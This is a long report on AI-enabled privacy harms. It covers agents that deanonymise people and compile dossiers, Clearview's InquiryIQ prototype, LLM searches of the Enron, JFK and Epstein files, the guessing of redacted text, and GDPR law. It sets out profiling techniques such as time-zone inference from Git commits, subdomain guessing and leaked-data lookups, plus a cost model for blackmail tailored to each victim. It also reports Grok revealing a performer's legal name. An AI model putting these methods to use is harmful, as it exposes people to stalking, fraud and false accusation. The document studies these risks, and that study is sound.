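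This supports the finding that agents can name people precisely and cheaply. Newer models are also much better at it. On a selected set of 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025, identified 42%, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95%. (The set contained only interviews that at least one model had solved, so these percentages are useful only for comparing models.)

The study also found that success depended heavily on who the target was. Averaged over all 15 combinations, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's university, field and publications are online and together fit one person, while an actor shares each film with a large cast. The main difficulty was finding the right page. When a search result mentioned the person, the models named them correctly 91% of the time.

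The 48% figure is weak evidence about people in general because all 822 had public web pages, and the LLM had instructions to include as many details from those pages in the interview as it naturally could. In the real interviews, the same researchers could verify only 3.4%. They used a smaller model and a stricter standard for those, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the real participants had probably also given fewer details that anyone could look up.

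Without any web search, three open-weight models still identified 15% to 28% of the people, presumably because they had read about them in training. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) calls earlier studies of authorship unreliable partly because they did not separate test texts from training data by date, so the models may have remembered the texts. The same doubt applies to the Hacker News and Reddit tests. Lermen and colleagues point out that their results improved when the model reasoned for longer, which suggests that it was not just remembering.

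Someone trying to identify a person doesn't care whether a model recalls the name from its training data or finds it on the web. But models remember the most written-about people best, so tests on them probably overstate the risk to everyone else.

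## Dossiers on named people compiled by AI agents

Once a searcher has someone's name, the next step is to look for their relatives, partners, addresses, old accounts and quarrels. Private investigators compile this information into a dossier and charge by the hour. Paleka and colleagues built an AI agent that writes such dossiers from sources anyone can query online. They compared it with professional investigators on a fixed set of questions, then asked volunteers to judge the agent's dossiers on themselves. The agent did the same online work for about an eighteenth of the price, but almost every dossier contained mistakes.

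### What the agent does

The researchers come from the university ETH Zurich and two research organisations, Cedar Research and METR. *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, describes how the agent works. The user supplies a name and enough detail to tell the person apart from namesakes. The agent then searches social networks, public registers, websites, photos and commercial databases, forms hypotheses, tests them against other sources and writes the dossier with almost no human help.

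Some of the agent's methods go beyond web search. For example, it inferred time zones from Git commits, the saved changes in a code repository, which normally record the local time and time zone. A programmer's public commits can therefore show roughly where in the world they were on a given day. The agent also guessed subdomains, the names a site's owner can put in front of the main address, which can lead to pages that nobody has linked to.

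The agent had no access to closed government or company systems, but its sources went beyond what people usually mean by "public documents". The commercial databases included services that search leaked data, so some of the information may have been online only because it had been stolen from a company. The official American definition of OSINT covers anything for sale, and a stalker would be unlikely to avoid such data. Still, an agent limited to what people and institutions had chosen to publish would probably find less. Because agents can use these databases, people can't protect themselves just by cleaning up their own posts.

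### Against three professional investigators

Paleka and colleagues hired three experienced private investigators, whose rates averaged $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about seven volunteers, on subjects such as family ties, romantic relationships and where the person lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services.

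They spent about four hours on each case. The table also gives the cost per correct answer, based on an average of 12.6 questions per volunteer.

| | Average cost per case | Correct answers | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | $284 | 55% | $41 |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | 55% | $2.30 |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% | $7.10 |

The agent's returns diminished quickly. Raising the budget from $16 to $70 produced about three more correct answers per person. These cost roughly $19 each, eight times as much as its early answers but less than half the average cost of the investigators' answers.

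The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators had answered. If those 15 are among the roughly 69 it got right on the larger budget, at least one investigator had answered each of the other 54 or so. In that case, a professional could also have found most of the agent's correct answers, but the agent found them more cheaply.

The test covered only seven people. A score of 55% on 88 answers would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way even if the answers were independent, and they aren't, because someone who keeps a low profile is hard to investigate on every question. The factor of 18 is sensitive to this error. If the investigators had scored 65%, the agent would have needed between $16 and $70 to match them, making it 4 to 18 times cheaper. But the agent beat them by 23 points for a quarter of the money, so it would take a very unlucky sample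 to reverse the result.

Antipov notes that the test also kept the investigators from interviewing witnesses, visiting places or using some offline sources. A neighbour may be able to say in a minute who lives in a house and who visits at weekends. The study therefore compares only desk research, and investigators who could also interview people and visit places might do much better on the same questions, at a higher price.

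Savings from LLMs can be much larger on simpler tasks. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, reports on a study of more than 435,000 Facebook advertisements seen by 891 people. LLMs inferred the viewers' personal traits from the advertisements over 200 times more cheaply than human analysts. The models were given the material for that task, whereas an agent that investigates someone has to search, open pages, discard namesakes and check what it finds, and every step adds token costs.

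### What people found in their own dossiers

In the larger part of the study, the agent wrote full dossiers on about 140 people who had given informed consent. A dossier averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology publication, reports that 89 of the volunteers read theirs in full and answered a questionnaire.

| Question | Answer |
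|---|---|
| Accuracy of the dossier, out of 10 | 8.2 on average |
| Found at least one fact they thought extremely hard to discover | about 80% |
| Number of surprising findings | median of 11 |
| Time a human would need for comparable work | median of 30 hours |
| Doubted that a specialist could do it at all | 12% |
| Saw a risk of serious harm from the information | 27% |
| Found at least one error | 97% |

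At the investigators' rate, 30 hours would cost $2,160, about 22 times the price of a dossier. This is close to the factor of 18 from the other test but adds little support for it, because it relies on the volunteers' guesses about how long an investigation takes. Most of them had probably never investigated anyone.

Some of the findings were serious. One volunteer's dossier included their home address, which they were sure they had never put online, and they concluded that the agent must have worked it out. The agent linked other volunteers to anonymous accounts they had used for years. It found one person's unpublicised family tie to a senior military officer. Another person's dossier mentioned a parent's disappearance many years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know about.

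Another dossier revealed that a volunteer's relative was in a psychiatric institution. The volunteer had agreed to be investigated, but probably no one had asked the relative. Exposing relatives is hard to avoid when the questions are about family. Some of the surprising information about volunteers also came from what relatives and acquaintances had left online, so a person who never posts anything can still have a detailed dossier if their family posts about them.

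Consent probably also affected who took part. People with the most to hide had the best reason to stay away, which would make the 27% too low as an estimate for everyone. On the other hand, some volunteers were probably easier to investigate than most people. At least one had written a scientific paper, and the agent's use of Git commits suggests that others had published code. In Wen and Li's simulated interviews, models confidently named professors far more often than actors. About 50 of the 140 never finished reading their dossier or didn't respond, perhaps because they found it upsetting or dull.

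### How harmless dates revealed an affair

One volunteer wrote that the agent had correctly uncovered an affair they thought they had hidden well. It had pieced together when the volunteer was with a former partner and with the current one, and the two periods overlapped.

In an invented example, a wedding guest posts an album in June 2021 with a caption describing Sam and Alex as a couple. In March 2024, Robin posts a photo with Sam to celebrate three years together, which means their relationship began three months before the wedding. Neither post is embarrassing on its own, but together they suggest that Sam's two relationships overlapped. The guest had never heard of Robin, and Robin may never have seen the album.

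Searching for a word or a pattern would not reveal this affair, because nobody wrote about it. The arithmetic is simple, but someone must first find both posts among thousands, establish that they show the same Sam, and think to compare the dates. A human investigator would do this for a client who suspected something, but few people would do it for a stranger just in case they found something. An agent told to write down everything it can find about someone's relationships will routinely build the timeline.

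The same reasoning can easily produce a false accusation. The guest might have uploaded pictures from an earlier wedding, Robin might be counting from the day they met, or Sam and Alex might have had an understanding. The posts and dates would be the same, but the conclusion would be wrong or at least unfair. Here the volunteer could confirm what had happened, while an employer or a suspicious spouse who bought the dossier would see only the dates.

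### Errors in the dossiers

It may seem odd that 97% of readers found an error and still rated their dossiers 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy. The explanation is that the dossiers are long. A closer analysis of 20 of them found that about 3% of the claims were false, while another 2% could not be settled either way. If errors occur independently, the chance that a dossier with n claims contains at least one false one is

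1 − 0.97ⁿ

which reaches 97% at about 115 claims. A text of 12,800 words can easily make more claims than that.

In one dossier, the agent mistook the family cat, which had a Facebook account, for the volunteer's sister. Another dossier wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, an accusation the volunteer said could end a career. According to 爱范儿, 13% of the false claims assessed could do serious harm.

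A low error rate does not make a long dossier safe to rely on. At these rates, a dossier with 200 claims would contain about six false ones. If 13% of those were seriously harmful, the average dossier would contain 0.8 seriously harmful falsehoods, and slightly more than half of all dossiers would contain at least one. The number of claims is made up, and the 13% may not apply to the 20 dossiers in the closer analysis.

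Errors in a dossier are harder to notice when most of its claims are true. A reader who checked ten randomly chosen claims would find all ten true about 74% of the time, and might then trust the rest. A false accusation about someone's career would be stated as confidently as the correct names of their school and parents.

Checking everything would remove most of the savings. If each of the 200 claims took three minutes to verify, the job would take ten hours and cost $720 at the investigators' rate, more than seven times the cost of the dossier. Whether buyers checked the claims would depend largely on what they stood to lose. A newspaper that might have to defend a libel suit would pay for the checking. An employer with 50 applicants for one job could drop anyone whose dossier looked bad. Those applicants would never learn why they were rejected, and they couldn't correct a dossier they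 didn't know existed.

Errors matter even less to a blackmailer or a stalker. A blackmailer can tell from the victim's reaction whether a claim is true, and a stalker who goes to the wrong address will frighten whoever lives there and then try again.

### Planting false information

If errors are so common, people might try to cause them on purpose. The researchers tested this with one volunteer by planting small, reversible false details that other people were unlikely to notice. They thanked a nonexistent girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed the birth year and home town on a social media profile, and slightly altered the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. The aim was to mislead the agent or make it waste its budget.

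Planting false details hardly worked. The agent compared them with other sources and wrote in the dossier that the volunteer was engaging in mild, deliberate obfuscation. The only measurable effect was that the agent spent an extra 5% of its budget looking for an invented girlfriend.

A 5% increase adds $5 to the price of a $100 dossier. Someone who wanted to double the price this way would need about 20 such decoys, each somewhere credible enough to be worth checking, and would have to live with them. The true birth year and home town were presumably still available elsewhere, so the false ones only created a contradiction for the agent to resolve. Decoys might work better for someone with little else online, because the agent would have less to check them against.

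This test involved only one person and deliberately modest lies, so a larger effort, such as several complete false profiles, might still work. But it does show that decoys can backfire in a way the person planting them may not expect. A dossier that mentions deliberate obfuscation makes its subject look like they have something to hide, and a suspicious reader may find that more interesting than the correct home town.

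### What the volunteers want assistants to do

Participants also answered a question about how AI assistants should respond when someone requests a profile of a person. Of the participants, 42% thought assistants should usually refuse and 14% thought they should usually help. The other 44% chose neither, which is understandable, since people also look up a new landlord, a business partner or a relative they have lost touch with.

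These participants had agreed to let an AI investigate them, so they may have been more relaxed about it than most people. They had also just read thousands of words about their own private lives, which could have made them more concerned. The survey is better evidence of how people feel after seeing a dossier than of what the public wants.

Paleka and colleagues withheld the agent because of the risk of misuse. They want AI companies to treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as a major form of misuse and to test new models for this ability before release, as the companies already do for cyberattacks.

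### Who would pay $100

Whether $100 is cheap enough for the mass profiling mentioned in the study's title depends on who is paying. A fraudster who expects to gain $5 from an ordinary person, as in the earlier invented example, would lose money even on the $16 version, so criminals who want to defraud millions of people still have better options.

Someone with a grudge needs only one dossier. Many people would hesitate to pay an investigator $2,160 to look into a former partner, and they would have to explain themselves to the investigator, who might refuse. At $100, a dossier compiled by an AI agent costs less than many people spend on a night out, so the price is less likely to deter them.

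Governments stand to save the most time and money. Suppose a government wants a dossier on each of 10,000 people who attended a demonstration. By the volunteers' estimate, this would take human investigators 300,000 hours, or 150 years of full-time work, and cost $21.6 million. The agent would do it for $1 million. The dossiers would total 128 million words. Nobody would read all of them, so the government would presumably use another LLM to pick out the people of interest. Because the dossiers would contain thousands of false claims, that LLM would pick some of the wrong people.

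It is difficult to know how often AI agents already compile dossiers on named people. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of large amounts of public and private data, and that AI can probably map relationships and identify targets. The campaign group says the agencies do this almost entirely in secret, so its wording is cautious. Its conclusions are weaker evidence than a measured test, but we can infer little from the absence of public cases when the users are secret services.

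### Clearview's prototype

The best-documented attempt to build a similar tool for the police is InquiryIQ, an AI assistant that starts from a face and searches online for other information about the person. It came to light by accident, and the magazine WIRED reported in September 2026 that Clearview AI was testing it. Clearview sells facial recognition to law enforcement and says it has more than 70 billion images of faces from the public internet.

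Antipov (2026), in *Оруэлл о таком даже не подозревал*, explains that the evidence came from files that Clearview's login page sent to every visitor's browser, even before the visitor had logged in. The files contained thousands of lines of code for InquiryIQ's interface, with instructions and warnings.

In the design shown in the files, an investigator runs an ordinary face search, selects the useful results, and can add the person's age, sex, race, and hair and eye colour. According to the interface, these details will help the AI make better decisions. InquiryIQ then searches for web pages and images, opens them, and runs facial recognition on the photos it finds. It uses the results to build a "Candidate Graph" of possible identities and connections, which may include addresses, phone numbers, employers, social media accounts, arrests, aliases and associates.

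The files cover only the interface, so they do not show how well InquiryIQ works. The dossier study makes it plausible that the tool could do days or weeks of research in minutes, but nobody outside the company has measured this. Clearview says that no police user has ever had access to the tool. The prototype offered a choice of language models, including some from Elon Musk's company xAI. Clearview says this was so its own developers could compare them, and that it has not yet decided whether any particular model is suitable.

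A tool like InquiryIQ would probably have a higher error rate than the study found. Paleka and colleagues gave their agent the right name and enough information to exclude namesakes, whereas InquiryIQ starts with a face match, which may be wrong. If it is wrong, the tool can complete every other step correctly and still produce an accurate dossier on an innocent person, including an address for the police to visit. Each time the tool runs facial recognition on a new photo, it could again confuse two people who look alike.

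Clearview evidently knows that errors are likely. Its interface warns that accounts, demographic details and arrest records may be incorrect, and officers must confirm that they have independently verified a finding before they add it to a profile. This rule helps only if officers actually check. They could click to confirm without doing so, and they have a reason to, since checking an old arrest record may take an afternoon and agencies buy such tools to save time.

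Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that Clearview calls InquiryIQ an "analyst assistant" and argues that automation could leave clearer records of how an investigator found something. This would be an advantage if the company delivers it, because a log of every search, page and model would let a defence lawyer find the step where the police mistook someone else for the suspect. Investigators who search websites by hand rarely leave such a complete record.

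### Tools already on sale, and a stage name

Thomson Reuters markets an AI agent called CLEAR Investigate, which plans its own steps and searches person records, business filings, news coverage, sanctions lists, company ownership data and the open web. The company says it lets fraud investigators spend less time searching and more time on analysis. Banks and public agencies have good reasons to check whom they are paying, but much of the same material would also go into an intrusive dossier. Such a check differs from an intrusive dossier mainly in who may use the tool and for what purpose.

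Some uses are commercial rather than criminal. Dupré (2026), in *Y Combinator "Customer Surveillance" Startup*, describes Outlit, a young company whose agents constantly watch the customers of firms that sell to other businesses and write detailed dossiers on them. The company, which has an interest in saying so, predicts that every firm will soon assign an agent to each of its customers. Paying a person to watch every customer would make little sense, so the prediction depends on agents making the work cheaper.

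A chatbot can also do harm without compiling a dossier. In early 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok reportedly revealed the legal name of a performer who worked under a stage name. Performers often do this so that the people who watch them cannot find their home or family. The legal name may well appear in a public record, and the performer's relatives and bank use it without harm. On Nissenbaum's theory, the violation is passing the name from those settings to an audience of strangers.

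Revealing someone's legal name can be enough to undo years of caution, and asking a chatbot for it takes almost no effort. The name gives a stalker what the agent in the dossier study needed to begin. If the chatbot gives the wrong name, the stalker starts investigating someone else.

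## Released mailboxes and government files

Courts, regulators and governments sometimes release whole collections of documents at once. The people who appear in them usually had no say, and nobody may have read every page beforehand. American regulators released the Enron emails in 2003. These came from the mailboxes of 150 employees and include private messages to spouses and friends.

### What an LLM found in the Enron mailboxes

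In their password search of these emails, Carlini and colleagues looked for secrets within single messages. To find disclosures that depend on context, they sorted the emails into 150 overlapping sets, one per employee. They gave each set to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and had it describe the people the employee wrote to.

The model reported that one employee was having an affair with a coworker. It identified the spouse from messages about groceries and errands, and found messages in which the employee flirted with someone else and arranged to meet in secret. A keyword search might have found the flirtatious emails, but it would not have shown that their author was married to another person.

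Reading the whole collection this way would cost several thousand dollars, compared with $60 to $100 for the password search, because only the more expensive model reliably found the affair. If the total were $4,500, each mailbox would cost $30 to read.

A single affair says little about precision or recall. The model may also have seen these old emails, or articles about them, in training.

The cost of each find depends heavily on how common the information is. The password search cost less than 17 cents per password. The LLM was worth its extra cost only if a password was worth more than 40 cents, or a credit card number more than $4.48. Carlini and colleagues also had a model search a million random pictures from LAION, a public collection of images from the web. The model flagged 210 as possibly showing private financial information, and a manual check confirmed 12. At about a cent per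 picture, each confirmed find cost more than $800.

LLMs also work in languages that older tools handle badly. The researchers translated 1,000 Enron documents, half of them containing passwords, into other languages. A conventional leak-detection tool did as well in French or Spanish as in English, but found about 100 fewer passwords in Japanese and only 21 in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin. The LLM's results varied by no more than 6%. LLMs have therefore removed the protection that someone whose emails leaked in Bengali used to have because nobody had written good patterns for the language.

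### Fitting the harm to the victim

Carlini and colleagues used the Enron emails as a stand-in for the files on a hacked computer. Criminals who break into computers today often use ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files and demands money to restore them. They do this to everyone, whatever the files contain. A simple model explains why:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of developing it

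An attack costs the same to develop for ten victims or ten thousand, so criminals look for something that almost anyone might pay for. Many people would pay more to keep a secret than to get their holiday photos back, but someone would have to read their files to find it. The researchers argue that LLMs can do this reading, which lets an attacker threaten each victim with whatever would hurt them most. Models also extracted information from 540 phone photos belonging to one of the researchers, including relatives' birth dates, home addresses and medical information from an invoice.

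Tailoring threats to each victim is more profitable than ransomware only if it brings in enough extra money to cover the cost of reading the victim's files. Suppose that criminals hack 10,000 computers and make an average of $10 from each with ransomware, and that tailored threats would raise the average to $25. If reading each computer's files costs $30, ransomware is more profitable. If it costs $3, tailored threats make $22 per computer after that cost, more than double the profit from ransomware.

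In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues thought such attacks were probably too expensive "for now". They cited an estimate that the price of a given level of LLM performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years. If prices have kept falling at that rate, reading the mailbox that cost $30 then would now cost between about 80 cents and $10. But the attacker must still contact the victim, make a believable threat and collect the money without getting caught, and cheaper reading does little to help with those steps.

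An attacker doesn't have to hack anything to read a released mailbox, so the development cost nearly disappears. But blackmail also becomes less attractive, because the secret is already public. The blackmailer can only threaten to draw attention to it, and a victim who pays is still exposed to the next person who runs a model over the same emails. Fraudsters can still use what they learn about someone's bank, boss and family to write a convincing message, even if others could learn it too.

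### Social Security numbers in the Kennedy files

On 18 March 2025, the U.S. National Archives posted more than 63,000 pages of records related to the assassination of President John F. Kennedy. Many had been public before with redactions, most of which were now gone. Haslett and Brennan (2025), in *Released JFK files reveal Social Security numbers of former staffers*, cite a *Washington Post* report that the files exposed the personal data of more than 200 former congressional staffers and others. For more than 80 of them, born between 1930 and 1952, the files gave both birth dates and Social Security numbers. A thief can use both to open accounts in someone's name.

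The *Post* later raised its count to more than 400 people. According to Malwarebytes' *Personal data revealed in released JFK files* (2025), the newspaper found about 3,500 instances of Social Security numbers, some repeated dozens of times. No account of the discovery mentions an LLM.

In testimony to Congress for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Davisson (2025, *Statement of John Davisson*) argued that the Archives seemed to have ignored its normal safeguards. The Archives had previously screened Kennedy records for the Social Security numbers of living people, but this time staff had about 24 hours to review 60,000 pages, or about 42 pages a minute.

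Courthouse News' *People named in JFK assassination documents are not happy* (2025) reports that the National Archives started screening for Social Security numbers the day after it published them. Officials promised the victims credit monitoring and new numbers. One document listed more than two dozen people who had applied for security clearances in the 1990s to review Kennedy records.

These pages were scans, many of them faint or handwritten, so pattern matching could miss Social Security numbers that it should find easily in clean text. Carlini and colleagues tested both methods on 83,741 pages, which may include files that the Archives added after the first evening.

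| Method | Distinct numbers found |
|---|---|
| Text-recognition program and leak-detection tool | 142 |
| LLM reading the page images | 708 |

The text-recognition program copied 369 of the numbers correctly, but the leak-detection tool missed most of these because it relied on nearby words such as "social security number", which the program had often garbled or moved away from the digits. The LLM flagged 767 numbers, of which 708 were real (92.3% precision), even though it refused to transcribe 1,067 of the images.

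Since each number should belong to one person, the LLM probably found people whom the *Post* had missed, unless the two counts cover different files. The Archives could have used the same method before publication. Instead of reading more than 80,000 pages, its staff would have had 767 candidates to check, and a few people could have checked them in an afternoon. They still couldn't have been sure of finding every number, because nobody has read all the pages to count how many the LLM missed.

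### Survivors' names in the Epstein files

The Justice Department's much larger release of its records on Jeffrey Epstein, the late convicted sex offender, went wrong despite human review. A 2025 law required the department to publish the records and to redact his victims' names and private information. The department said 500 reviewers worked on this, according to CP24's *Epstein survivors sue Justice Department and Google over release of private information* (2026).

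Bloomberg Government's *DOJ’s Epstein Files Staffing Surge Beset by ‘Very Rocky Start’* (2026) describes a team of 232 employees who were each expected to review 1,000 pages a day. That target leaves about 29 seconds per page in an eight-hour day, and more than two-thirds of the team missed it.

The largest batch came out on 30 January 2026. Reporters from the Associated Press and other news organisations found nude photos, victims' names and faces, and complete bank account and Social Security numbers in it, according to The Independent's *Epstein files reveal sensitive private information despite redaction efforts*. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 exposed names in a review reproduced in To Vima's *Epstein files release exposes names of at least 43 victims*. The victims' lawyers had given the department a list of 350 names in December. They complained that it had not even searched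 the files for those names, a task that costs almost nothing and needs no LLM.

The department said that 0.1% of the released pages contained unredacted information identifying victims. That is still 1,000 pages per million, and it includes only the errors that someone had noticed by then. A low error rate per page also does little to protect a victim who appears on many pages, since one missed name is enough to identify them.

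DW's *Epstein files* (2026), an investigation by the German broadcaster, found that the department had redacted a survivor's name throughout the transcript of her testimony, except on the last page, where a lawyer thanked her by name. DW also found two copies of a call to a tip line, one with the caller's phone number bleeped out and the other with the caller's full name and number.

A reviewer who checks one file at a time can't notice that text redacted in one copy is visible in another. The Justice Department's review instructions told staff to evaluate each document on its own when deciding whether the law covered it. If staff also made redactions this way, they would have missed these inconsistencies.

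DW found these errors without an LLM. It downloaded more than 800,000 files from the department's website and computed a hash for each, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the file changes. It then used the hashes to compare the files with an earlier copy that volunteers had saved. More than 500,000 files had since disappeared from the website, and others had new redactions. Dozens of files still identified survivors, witnesses or informants six months after the release.

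In an earlier batch, officials had apparently drawn black boxes over the text without deleting it, so readers could copy the words underneath. Social media users noticed the problem, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files*.

LLMs may have made the harm worse after the release. In a class action on behalf of about 100 Epstein survivors, the plaintiffs say that strangers have called, emailed and threatened them. Bloomberg Government's *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release of Personal Data* reports their claim that Google's AI Mode, which answers search queries in prose, produced content that let anyone contact victims. The court has not established this, and the Justice Department, Google and xAI have asked it to dismiss the claims, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional*.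 If the allegation is true, a stranger could get a survivor's contact details by searching for their name, without having to find the right page among millions.

AI tools may also have contributed to the redaction failures. Keough (2025), in *DOJ AI Tools Lead Epstein Files Redactions*, cites unnamed federal prosecutors who said the department had used AI tools to search nearly all the documents. The story comes from a small local outlet, and the department's public statements emphasise its human reviewers. In November 2026, the Republican-led House Oversight Committee criticised the administration for botching the release (Scripps News, *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records*, 2026).

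### Redacting with LLMs and guessing what is redacted

Governments have good reasons to want machine help with redaction. Klein (2024), in *AI and Declassification*, notes that the Obama presidential library holds 250 terabytes of digital records, compared with four terabytes in the Clinton library. American agencies are supposed to review secret documents for release after 25 years, but they already lack the staff. The State Department therefore trained models on its reviewers' past decisions and now uses them to largely automate its review of diplomatic cables. The models had processed more than 450,000 cables by August 2024.

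Klein, a former chair of the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, worries that foreign intelligence services can use the same technology to recover what the reviewers removed. An LLM learns to predict missing text from the text around it, and a redacted document leaves plenty of that text visible. The black box also shows how long the missing text is. If a report says that an officer met a source in a city, and the box has room for five letters, the city could be Paris or Cairo but not Buenos Aires.

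The adversary can also combine documents. A model that reads thousands of releases may learn patterns in how officials describe a secret programme or in what they choose to redact. Klein thinks comparing redacted and unredacted versions of the same document would be especially useful, because the model can check its guesses against the unredacted version. The Epstein files show how easily both versions can become public. When an agency adds a redaction to a file that others have already saved, anyone with both copies can compare them to find the sensitive passage.

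Klein offers no measurements, but expects most guesses to be wrong and thinks a few correct ones would justify the effort. That is plausible if analysts can identify the correct guesses by checking them against other intelligence. Otherwise, a list of 20 possible cities may be little more useful than the redaction itself.

Carlini and colleagues doubt that LLMs do much for governments, which already have all the resources they need for sophisticated cyberattacks. Klein replies, in effect, that even a large intelligence service has a limited number of analysts who know the United States well. Klein is probably right when it comes to reading old archives. Few services would have their best analysts read millions of dull pages, but they could easily use a model to do it.

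Klein's most practical suggestion is to replace black boxes with a general description in square brackets, as two Canadian oversight bodies do. The reader sees "[a specific document]", which doesn't reveal the length of the original text. This works only for new reports, since historians want to see an old document as its author wrote it. Klein also wants agencies to test planned releases by having LLMs try to guess the redacted parts. Passing this test offers only limited reassurance, because the document will still be public when better models appear. Klein rejects drastic cuts in what governments release, because they would make the public trust intelligence agencies even less.

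Agencies have since made more use of automation. In June 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, said that AI tools had greatly sped up the release of files on the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. According to ODNI's *DNI Transcript at AWS Summit* (2025), the tools looked for material that might be sensitive for living relatives, among other things. Gabbard gave no error rates and did not say whether the tools had checked for the Social Security numbers that were exposed in the March files.

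### What lawyers pay for machine reading

Each side in a lawsuit may have to hand over relevant emails and files, so lawyers have long paid people to read large collections of documents. This work, called eDiscovery, provides a market price for having AI read documents. Robinson (2026), in *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey*, asked people in the business to choose price bands for review with generative AI and for review by lawyers.

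| AI review compared with | Answers | AI in a lower band | Bands meet at 50 cents | Could not be ranked | AI in a higher band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers working on site | 23 | 18 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Lawyers working remotely | 24 | 15 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

The survey received only 47 responses, which report what people believe they pay or charge rather than invoiced prices. Robinson is also an executive at a company that sells AI-assisted review, and some respondents have ties to that company or to the survey's organisers. Still, AI review is probably cheaper, since no respondent who priced both AI and human review put AI in a higher price band. The size of the saving is much less certain, because the price per document may leave out the cost of human quality checks and of handling files that the software can't process.

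These prices are a poor guide to what a criminal would pay. At 50 cents per document, reading the half million Enron emails would cost $250,000, at least 2,500 times what Carlini and colleagues estimated for their password search. The arXiv search cost less than a tenth of a cent per submission, not counting manual checks. Besides the LLM's answers, a law firm pays for secure storage, checks and someone who can defend the method in front of a judge, none of which a thief needs.

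### What journalists and historians gain

Carlini and colleagues also used a model to analyze 680 recordings of Enron business calls, about 23 hours of audio, for at most $15. The model found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company. In one, a caller asked power plant staff to get creative and come up with a reason to shut down. Without a tip, a reporter or regulator would once have had to listen to all 23 hours to find that call.

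Historians have a similar problem with the Kennedy files. The author Gerald Posner told the Associated Press that the Archives used to provide a search guide, which let researchers find every document that mentioned a particular official and compare it with the previous release. The March 2025 files came without one. An LLM could build a rough guide, and the Social Security test suggests it would be much better than one made with older software. In that test, the LLM read almost twice as many numbers correctly as the text-recognition program, and it should also read names and dates better on the same faint or handwritten pages. Historians can tolerate some errors in a guide because they will check the original page before quoting it.

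The same search often turns up both useful and harmful information. Besides the evidence against Enron, the model picked out card numbers and secret codes that people had read aloud on the phone. A journalist can publish the evidence and leave out the private details, as DW did when it described the survivor's transcript without naming her, but anyone else who runs the search will also get those details.

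## What privacy law says about machine reading of public documents

Whether it is legal to use a machine to search public documents for personal facts depends largely on where the searcher and the people in the documents live. In the United States it is usually legal, and the law mainly limits what the searcher may do with the results. In the European Union, the searcher needs a legal justification for the search itself and usually has to tell the people in the documents about it.

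### Public data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, including information that is already public. In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted an earlier law the same way in a case about Satakunnan Markkinapörssi, a Finnish company that republished people's tax data, which are public in Finland. The GDPR's definition of "processing" includes collecting, storing and consulting data, so giving an LLM a public document about someone is also processing.

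Posts under a pseudonym can be personal data. Under the GDPR's preamble, whether a writer is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified two thirds of a group of Hacker News users at $1 to $4 per search. As such searches get cheaper, pseudonyms protect people less in practice, but more pseudonymous text should fall under the GDPR.

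A searcher must have one of six legal bases to process personal data. Consent is impractical when the searcher doesn't yet know who is in the documents. Public universities and authorities can sometimes rely on a task in the public interest, but most others would have to claim a "legitimate interest". The Court of Justice of the European Union's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), which concerned Facebook's tracking of its users on other websites, allows this only if the company has told people what interest it is pursuing, the processing is limited to what is strictly necessary, and people's own rights do not outweigh that interest. The company must use a less intrusive method if one would work as well.

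A researcher who wants to know how often papers contain passwords can probably meet these conditions, especially if they search for nothing else. A company that compiles dossiers on everyone in case a customer asks for one would struggle to show that this is necessary, and a fraudster has no legitimate interest.

Article 14 of the GDPR applies when someone obtains personal data from a source other than the person it describes. Within a month at most, the searcher must tell them who is processing the data, why, on what legal basis, and where it came from, including whether the source was public. Dubniczky and colleagues' search of arXiv cost less than a tenth of a cent per submission. If a letter costs $1, informing one author per submission would cost over a thousand times as much as reading the files, and the searcher would lose most of the savings from using an LLM.

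The duty to inform people has exceptions, for example when informing them is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would defeat the purpose of the search. The exception for effort is aimed particularly at research and archives, and anyone who uses it must protect people in other ways, such as by publishing a notice. It probably covers Dubniczky and colleagues, who considered it infeasible to write to everyone and contacted authors about the most serious leaks where they could. Businesses find it harder to rely on this exception. In 2019, the Polish regulator ruled against Bisnode, a company that had collected data on millions of people from public business registers. Bisnode had emailed about 90,000 of them and put a notice on its website for the rest, because letters would have been too expensive. More than 12,000 of those who got the email objected to the processing.

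The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities. The Court of Justice interprets this exemption narrowly, and in 2014 it refused to apply it to a home security camera that also filmed the street. Someone who has an AI agent compile a dossier on a former partner could still try to claim the exemption, and laws against stalking are more likely to stop them than the GDPR.

### Sensitive data "manifestly made public"

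Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to some kinds of data, including data that reveal a person's health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. Processing such data is illegal unless one of ten exceptions applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public".

In the Facebook case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. Under this ruling, an agent that wrongly concludes someone is gay still processes sensitive data. A search for passwords can also fall under Article 9 if the model reads about a co-author's illness along the way.

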